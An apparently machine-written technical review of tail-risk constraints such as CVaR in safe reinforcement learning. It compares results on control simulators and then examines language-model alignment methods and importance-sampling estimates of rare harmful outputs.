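McCarthy and colleagues also tested the agents on CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent manages a building's electricity and has to prepare for power cuts. The cost limit was 720 per simulated month. CVaR over the worst 5% was 861 for SAC-Lagrangian, 700 for WCSAC and 703 for ORAC, so only the two tail-constrained agents met the limit. But WCSAC's CVaR was only about 12% above its mean cost of 623, and switching from SAC-Lagrangian to WCSAC lowered the mean by nearly as much as the CVaR. During power cuts, the share of energy demand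 left unmet rose slightly, from 61% with SAC-Lagrangian to 66% with WCSAC and 63% with ORAC. The tail constraint mostly made ordinary months more comfortable, although ORAC also reduced temperature violations during power cuts from 73% of the time to 65%.

Evidence on the spectral-risk method is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues report that it earned the highest reward of the risk-constrained algorithms that satisfied the constraints in all their continuous-control tasks, but that ranking doesn't measure the size of the tail. McCarthy and colleagues improved WCSAC in Safety-Gymnasium and CityLearn by adopting the method's handling of CVaR. With the same change, however, WCSAC never found the right route in the maze, so they went back to the original version there.

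### The same agent with different limits

Three of these experiments vary the treatment of cost for a similar agent, but none directly compares a mean limit, a CVaR limit and a sigmoid limit on the same agent with everything else equal.

Keswani and colleagues trained Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic with tail fractions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 1 is the mean constraint. Smaller fractions gave lower average costs at competitive returns, while the agent with the mean constraint often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. The researchers measured only mean cost. Since CVaR is never below the mean, a CVaR limit of 25 forces the mean lower, and a mean limit of 15 might have had the same effect. In the main results, which also report only mean cost, the method has the lowest cost or ties for it in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In a driving simulator with a strict limit of 0.1, no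 method brought even the mean within the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail when they changed OQ-SAC's penalty from the predicted CVaR of the worst quarter to the predicted mean. On Hopper, the mean version had a CVaR of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, compared with 1.0 and 877 for the full method. On HalfCheetah, both had a CVaR of zero. Penalizing CVaR instead of the mean brought no visible benefit on either task. The test is limited because both versions penalize cost with a fixed weight instead of enforcing a budget. Both also learned to avoid speeding almost completely, and when nearly every episode has zero cost, the mean and CVaR are both close to zero.

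Tangri and Calliess provide the closest comparison. They used essentially the same policy update with three constraints, each meant to keep the exceedance probability at or below 2%: a direct limit on the violation indicator, a CVaR limit, and their own Cantelli condition on the mean and standard deviation. The CVaR version adds a distributional critic.

The tasks are EcoAnt, in which a walking robot has a limited battery; a custom version of PointGoal; and IcyLake, a small grid where icy tiles incur a cost. Each cell lists the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, the share of 30 seeds for which that figure was at most 2%, and the return.

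| Task and cost limit | Indicator | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 0.2% / 100% / 81 |
| PointGoal, 100 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

In theory, any policy that satisfies the CVaR limit also satisfies the indicator limit. But in EcoAnt, the agent with the CVaR limit broke the budget more often than the agent with the indicator limit, so it can't have satisfied the CVaR limit. Another agent with a CVaR limit, built on PPO, exceeded the budget in 35% of IcyLake episodes, and none of the 12 settings tried brought that below 32%. Two agents with the same constraint thus ended at 2% and 35%, a larger gap than any between constraints in the table.

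The Cantelli agent had the fewest violations, but its return was only about 6% of an unconstrained PPO agent's, which was 1,321 in EcoAnt and 69 in PointGoal. In both tasks, every seed still violated the Cantelli condition itself. The agents met the 2% target anyway because the inequality overstates the risk and training kept pushing them towards the condition.

Tangri and Calliess report how often episodes exceed the limit but not by how much, so the experiment can't show whether the CVaR limit made violations less severe.

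### Comparing scores across papers

Each of these studies measured a different quantity.

| Study | Quantity measured | Cost limit | Episodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | average cost of the worst 10% | 25 | 100 after training |
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | average cost of the worst 50% and 25% | 10 | 100 after training |
| McCarthy and colleagues, CityLearn | average cost of the worst 5% | 720 | after training |
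| Keswani and colleagues | mean cost | 25 | 30 after training |
| Tangri and Calliess | share of episodes over the limit | 5.5 to 150 | second half of training |
| *SteinGate* | share of episodes within the limit | 25 | last fifth of training |

Even with equal limits, such scores only bound each other. Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic has a mean cost of about 17 on PointGoal1, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ could be anywhere from 17 to 169. The share of episodes over budget narrows down CVaR even less, because an episode over budget can have a cost of 26 or several hundred.

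Scores taken during training also mix many versions of a policy and include the random actions it uses to explore. Tetteh and Fleming tested one final policy and removed that randomness by always using the policy's mean action.

*SteinGate* shows why the measure matters. On PointGoal1, 98.7% of its late training episodes were within the budget of 25, which looks like the tail control that the 38 runs failed to achieve. But if the other 1.3% cost 200 on average, they alone contribute

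$$\frac{0.013 \times 200}{0.1} = 26$$

to CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the policy fails a limit of 25. An average of 200 is plausible, given that the violations in the two-hazard run averaged between 177 and 194.

Smaller violations could also make the policy fail, because the other episodes in the worst tenth have costs too. If those other 8.7% of episodes cost 15 each, they add about 13 to CVaR, and the policy fails if its violations cost more than about 92 on average. If the violations averaged only 30, CVaR would be about 17 and the policy would pass.

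A test of 100 episodes might be inconclusive. With a violation rate of 1.3%, it contains no violation 27% of the time and exactly one 36% of the time. A policy with one violation costing 200 can still pass if the other nine episodes in the tail have an average cost of no more than about 5.5.

*SteinGate* also used 10 million training steps, ten times as many as Tetteh and Fleming. CPO's results were very different in the two sets of experiments. Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policies had a return of 2.9 and a mean cost of 19 on PointGoal1. In the *SteinGate* experiments, only about a quarter of CPO's episodes were within budget, and those had an average return of 19.2. Some of the 38 failed runs might also have turned out differently with more training.

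Both results can be right. Tetteh and Fleming looked for a policy that controls the tail without giving up much return. SteinGate's return on PointGoal1 was about 9.8, roughly half of CPO's in the same experiments, so it might not meet that standard even if its CVaR was below 25. A return of 9.8 with a CVaR below 25 would still be far better than the near-zero returns of the stricter constraints. The individual costs of the 1.3% of episodes over budget would show whether SteinGate's CVaR was that low.

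## How are tail constraints used with language models?

In the control tasks, a programmer defines the cost, such as one unit per step of speeding. No such formula measures the harm in a language model's text, so researchers usually train another model to score it.

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the starting state, each word or piece of a word is an action, and one answer is an episode.

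### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, separates help from harm. People judge the two qualities separately, a reward model learns to score helpfulness, and a cost model learns to score harmfulness. The language model then has to maximise expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

where $C$ is the cost model's score for the whole answer. A further penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. This is the mean constraint, and Dai and colleagues enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, using a moving average of recent scores to estimate the expected cost.

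*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the multiplier's update rule. With $J$ for the estimated violation and $\eta$ for the step size, it is

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\lambda_{\text{old}}\,J .$$

Under this rule the multiplier $\lambda$ never reaches zero, whereas it can under the simpler rule described at the start. But a small step changes $\lambda$ by about $\eta\lambda^2 J$, so the same violation moves it only a hundredth as far at $\lambda = 0.1$ as at $\lambda = 1$. A long run of safe answers makes $\lambda$ small, so a burst of harmful ones has little effect on it at first.

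Costs can also be negative with language models, which weakens the mean constraint. A model that scores −10 on 60% of its answers and +10 on the other 40% has a mean cost of −2, so it satisfies a limit of zero even though the cost model rates those 40% as clearly harmful. Markov's inequality, which let the mean constraint bound the probability of extreme episodes, no longer applies because it requires nonnegative costs.

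### What a harm score measures

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how the cost model learns. For each prompt, people say which of two answers is more harmful and label each answer safe or unsafe. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the cost model $c$ minimises the average of

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_1 c(y_1)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_2 c(y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

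The first term fits the comparisons. It depends only on differences between scores, so it would leave the zero point arbitrary on its own. The other two terms set zero as the score at which safe and unsafe labels are equally likely.

A score therefore roughly indicates how likely it is, according to the cost model, that people would call the answer unsafe. A score of 3 means a probability of about 95%. An obvious insult can score higher than medical advice whose danger most readers wouldn't recognise. CVaR averages these scores as if they were amounts of harm, and a different but equally accurate way of scoring could change which of two language models looks safer.

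The scores are also least reliable in the high-cost tail, which is the part CVaR uses. A score of 10 means a 99.995% probability that the answer is unsafe. Raising the score to 20 reduces the label term of the training loss for an unsafe answer by less than 0.00005, so the labels have almost no effect on which of the two scores the cost model learns. Comparisons between two very harmful answers help to order them, but once the gap between their scores is large, the comparisons do little to determine its size.

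Scoring errors can push harmful answers out of the tail. Suppose 1% of answers are seriously harmful and score 5, while 10% are harmless answers about violence that mistakenly score 8. The highest-scoring tenth then consists entirely of harmless answers, and a CVaR constraint at $\alpha = 0.1$ trains the model to stop writing about violence.

A sigmoid suits these scores better than most costs. With its centre at zero and a width of 1, the test function is $\sigma$. If the cost model's probabilities are accurate, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(C)]$ is the share of answers that people would label unsafe, so a risk budget of 0.01 allows at most 1% of answers to be unsafe by that standard. This sigmoid does not account for severity, but the score contained little reliable information about severity anyway.

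### High confidence about the mean

*Safe RLHF* does not guarantee that the finished model meets its cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), by Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues, adds a test on held-out data. The method, HC-RLHF, computes an upper confidence bound on cost and returns the trained model only if the bound is within the limit. In their experiments, it also produced more helpful and less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, according to both the learned models and a GPT judge.

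The guarantee covers the expected cost, and its confidence level reflects randomness in the data. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of +50. The mean is −4.45, and a test on 1,000 answers would typically give an upper bound of about −4.2 at 95% confidence, using a normal approximation, so the model easily passes a limit of zero. With more test data the guarantee would be firmer, but the model would still pass with 1% of its answers at a cost of 50. The same kind of test could instead bound the expected sigmoid of the cost, which would give a guarantee about how often harm occurs.

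### Comparing the whole distribution with a reference model

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) introduce Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces the constraint on mean cost with a comparison of cost distributions. They want the trained model's costs to be at least as low as the reference model's at every quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

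Let $Q(u)$ be the trained model's cost at position $u$ when answers run from the least to the most costly, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ the same for the reference model. A weight $w(u)$ sets how much each position counts. The total improvement and the total worsening are

$$I_w = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q(u)\bigr)^+ du , \qquad W_w = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\bigl(Q(u) - Q_{\text{ref}}(u)\bigr)^+ du .$$

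Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so $I_w - W_w$ is the weighted average of $Q_{\text{ref}} - Q$. If the weight never decreases with $u$, that average is the difference between two spectral risk measures:

$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C) = I_w - W_w .$$

If nothing gets worse, an improvement of at least $\kappa$ lowers the spectral risk by at least $\kappa$. The spectral risk is the mean when all the weights are equal, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ when only the top tenth is weighted.

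RAD trains on the constraint $I_w \ge \kappa$, which is weaker than dominance because it does not limit $W_w$. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, and the trained model's cost is −12 in 90% of answers and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, $I_w$ is 10.8, so the trained model satisfies the constraint for $\kappa = 10$ even though a tenth of its answers are now much worse. Its mean cost is −0.8, so it would fail a constraint that the mean be at most −10. In general, any model that lowers the mean cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the RAD constraint with equal weights, but a model can satisfy that constraint without lowering the mean by $\kappa$.

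With CVaR weights, the constraint rejects this model, but a similar problem remains within the tail. If the worst tenth of the reference model's answers all cost 20, a model that costs 500 in 1% of answers and 0 in the next 9% shows an improvement of 18, even though its CVaR has risen from 20 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues say that the worsening typically approaches zero as training converges. Limiting $W_w$ directly would ensure that the worsening stays small.

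In training, the algorithm scores sampled answers from both models and computes matching quantiles. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, supplies a smoothed version of the total gap. Each answer then receives credit for every quantile at or above its own cost, in proportion to how much lowering that quantile would increase the improvement. (An exact derivative of a quantile would also divide by the density of costs there. The published formula leaves this factor out, and so gives less weight to the tail, where costs are sparse.)

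Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on preferences from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset that judges helpfulness and harm separately. They required an improvement of 10 over the reference model and gave Safe RLHF a mean cost limit of −10. These requirements are comparable because the reference model's mean cost was about zero. The table shows averages over three seeds. In the third column, a positive number means lower risk than Safe RLHF under that row's weighting, but the scale differs between rows. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts.

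| Weighting | Answers scored safe | Risk reduction against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Value at risk | 88% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Power | 96% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
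| Exponential | 96% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The CVaR row is the most informative because that model had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, so the weighting changed the shape of the distribution as intended. The model also won less often on helpfulness. The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker. Chittepu and colleagues claim that RAD models consistently give safe answers more often, but two versions in the table give them less often. Safe RLHF also used a different optimiser, and the cost model that scored the tail was also used in training. HarmBench avoids that last problem, but the CVaR model's lead there is smaller than the variation between seeds, and win counts don't measure how bad the worst answers are.

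### One model for several tail fractions

A designer who trains with CVaR has to fix $\alpha$ before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can change it afterwards. Training maximises the average reward of the model's worst answers without a cost budget, so the method uses a tail objective rather than a tail constraint.

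The method applies the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula to rewards instead of losses. One network predicts the reward threshold for each prompt and each $\alpha$, while the language model learns to raise the rewards that fall below it. Inside the language model, a small network mixes five sets of parameter adjustments according to $\alpha$. The adjustments add about 1% to the number of parameters.

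Liu, Wu and colleagues trained at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the fractions in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table gives the average score (higher is better) of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers on two tasks: avoiding harmful answers and writing positive film reviews.

| Training | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
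|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches a separate model for each level. But on the harm task, adjusting $\alpha$ hardly matters, because the model trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ does almost as well at every level. The score on that task measures only harm, so caution does not lower it. There is a real tradeoff on the film reviews, but the scores there vary by 0.2 or more between seeds. A task where being more helpful risks more harm would be a better test of whether operators need to adjust $\alpha$.

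Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't solve the problem of choosing $\alpha$, and that a learned score is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. They also warn that an operator could raise $\alpha$ to make a model less careful, and recommend restricting $\alpha$ to a tested range when the model is used in medicine or law.

### Learning from answers the model rarely gives

Policy-gradient training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces one. As training succeeds, bad answers become rarer and the model learns from them less often. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to produce answers that are both low in reward and relatively likely under the main model. Training then raises the main model's expected reward as usual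 and also lowers the probability of those answers.

The extra push is closely related to the test functions described earlier. Zhao and colleagues weight each answer in proportion to its probability times $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ a positive constant. If the second model samples from these weights exactly, the update follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - k\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta R}\bigr] ,$$

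where $k$ sets the strength of the push. With $-R$ as the cost, the second term is a multiple of the entropic risk. The logarithm keeps the pressure on when bad answers are already rare. If bad answers dominate the expectation, making them ten times rarer lowers the logarithm by the same amount whether they start at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method, RePULSe, on a single prompt with two-token answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then almost stopped improving. RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

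The next experiments used models of 135 million and one billion parameters, with answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens. RePULSe produces two sets of samples, which takes about twice the computation, so it got half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better tradeoff between average return and the share of bad answers, particularly when that share was low. Measuring CVaR instead led to similar conclusions. In a small test with ten adversarial prompts, attacks also appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe.

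An answer counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or below −7 for the larger one. These strict thresholds were chosen by reading examples, because nonsense and irrelevant answers also tended to get low rewards. This supports the concern that a learned score mixes different kinds of failure near the tail.

The method's advantage depends on training the model close to convergence. When the penalty for diverging from the original model was small, standard methods with the full number of updates did better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the method to work less well on well-trained models, because a model that almost never gives a bad answer leaves the second model little to learn from. The second model is also hazardous because it is trained to produce harmful text.

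### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can also measure a rare harm without changing the model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers contains no harmful one 95% of the time. Now suppose another model gives the same harmful answers, in the same proportions, half the time. Each is $0.5/0.0001 = 5{,}000$ times as likely as under the original model, so it should count as 1/5,000 of an answer. If 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, the estimate is

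$$\frac{250 \times 0.0002}{500} = 0.0001 .$$

The standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million answers to do as well.

In practice, weights vary between answers, and the method can fail without warning. Suppose the harm comes in two kinds, each with a probability of 0.00005. The second model produces one kind half the time and the other only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers nearly always misses the second kind, so the estimate comes out at about 0.00005, half the true probability, with a small apparent error. About one sample in 200 includes the second kind, with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 0.01. Over many samples, the estimates average to the true probability of 0.0001.

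Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to open models. They sample answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from an unsafe variant $q$ of the target model $p$. A judge model gives $h = 1$ for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the estimated risk for a prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i) .$$

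A brute-force test of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests shows why judging a model by a single answer to each request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

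Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest at that level, because a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. They left out requests with a brute-force estimate of zero, so the remaining brute-force estimates at this level tend to be too high. They acknowledge that brute-force estimates are less reliable for very rare harms. Some of their importance sampling estimates are as low as about 5 in a trillion, which can't be checked directly.

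The judge's errors also limit the accuracy of the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 looks like 2 in 10,000, however many samples the evaluator draws. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

### The tail over answers and the tail over prompts

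A language model's answers vary with the prompt and with the random choice of words. In an invented example, two models give answers that cost 0 if harmless and 100 if harmful. Model A always answers 1% of prompts harmfully and never the others. Model B has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt.

| Quantity, with α = 0.1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over all prompts and answers together | 10 | 10 |
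| CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR for the worst prompt | 100 | 10 |

Chittepu and colleagues pool prompts and answers, as in the second row. Liu, Wu and colleagues compute CVaR for each prompt and then average, as in the third, so their objective penalizes Model A's dangerous prompts no more than the mean does. This average can't exceed the pooled CVaR, for the same reason that tossing a coin between two policies can't lower CVaR. The last row matters most if attackers choose the prompts, because they will look for the 1% of prompts that always work.

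Angell and colleagues find that risk depends heavily on the prompt's wording. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways that generally kept its meaning and were not designed as attacks. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A low risk for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the risk is low for similar prompts.

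The method extends its estimates to new prompts using the fact that if a share $s$ of prompts has a risk above some level, the chance that $n$ prompts include at least one of them is $1 - (1-s)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, a service that receives 5,000 prompts will almost certainly get one. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests agreed well with the other 70%. But the split was random, so almost every original request had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

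### From single answers to long episodes

In all these experiments, an episode is one answer with one score at the end. A model that uses tools may instead take hundreds of actions, so small risks add up. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, an episode of 1,000 actions causes it almost 10% of the time. Cost can also accumulate over the episode, so the model would need its running cost as an input to act on a tail constraint properly. A judge that reads only the final answer would miss harm done along the way, such as a deleted file.

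Angell and colleagues propose extending their estimator to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the probability ratios from all turns, but they leave this for future work. A few conversations with very large products can determine the whole estimate, which is a serious obstacle here, as it was for reusing old training episodes.

Evidence from training is equally limited. The experiments with RAD, adjustable tail fractions and RePULSe used models of at most eight billion parameters, and none trained a tool-using agent. None of these papers reports that a developer has trained a released model or agent under a tail constraint.
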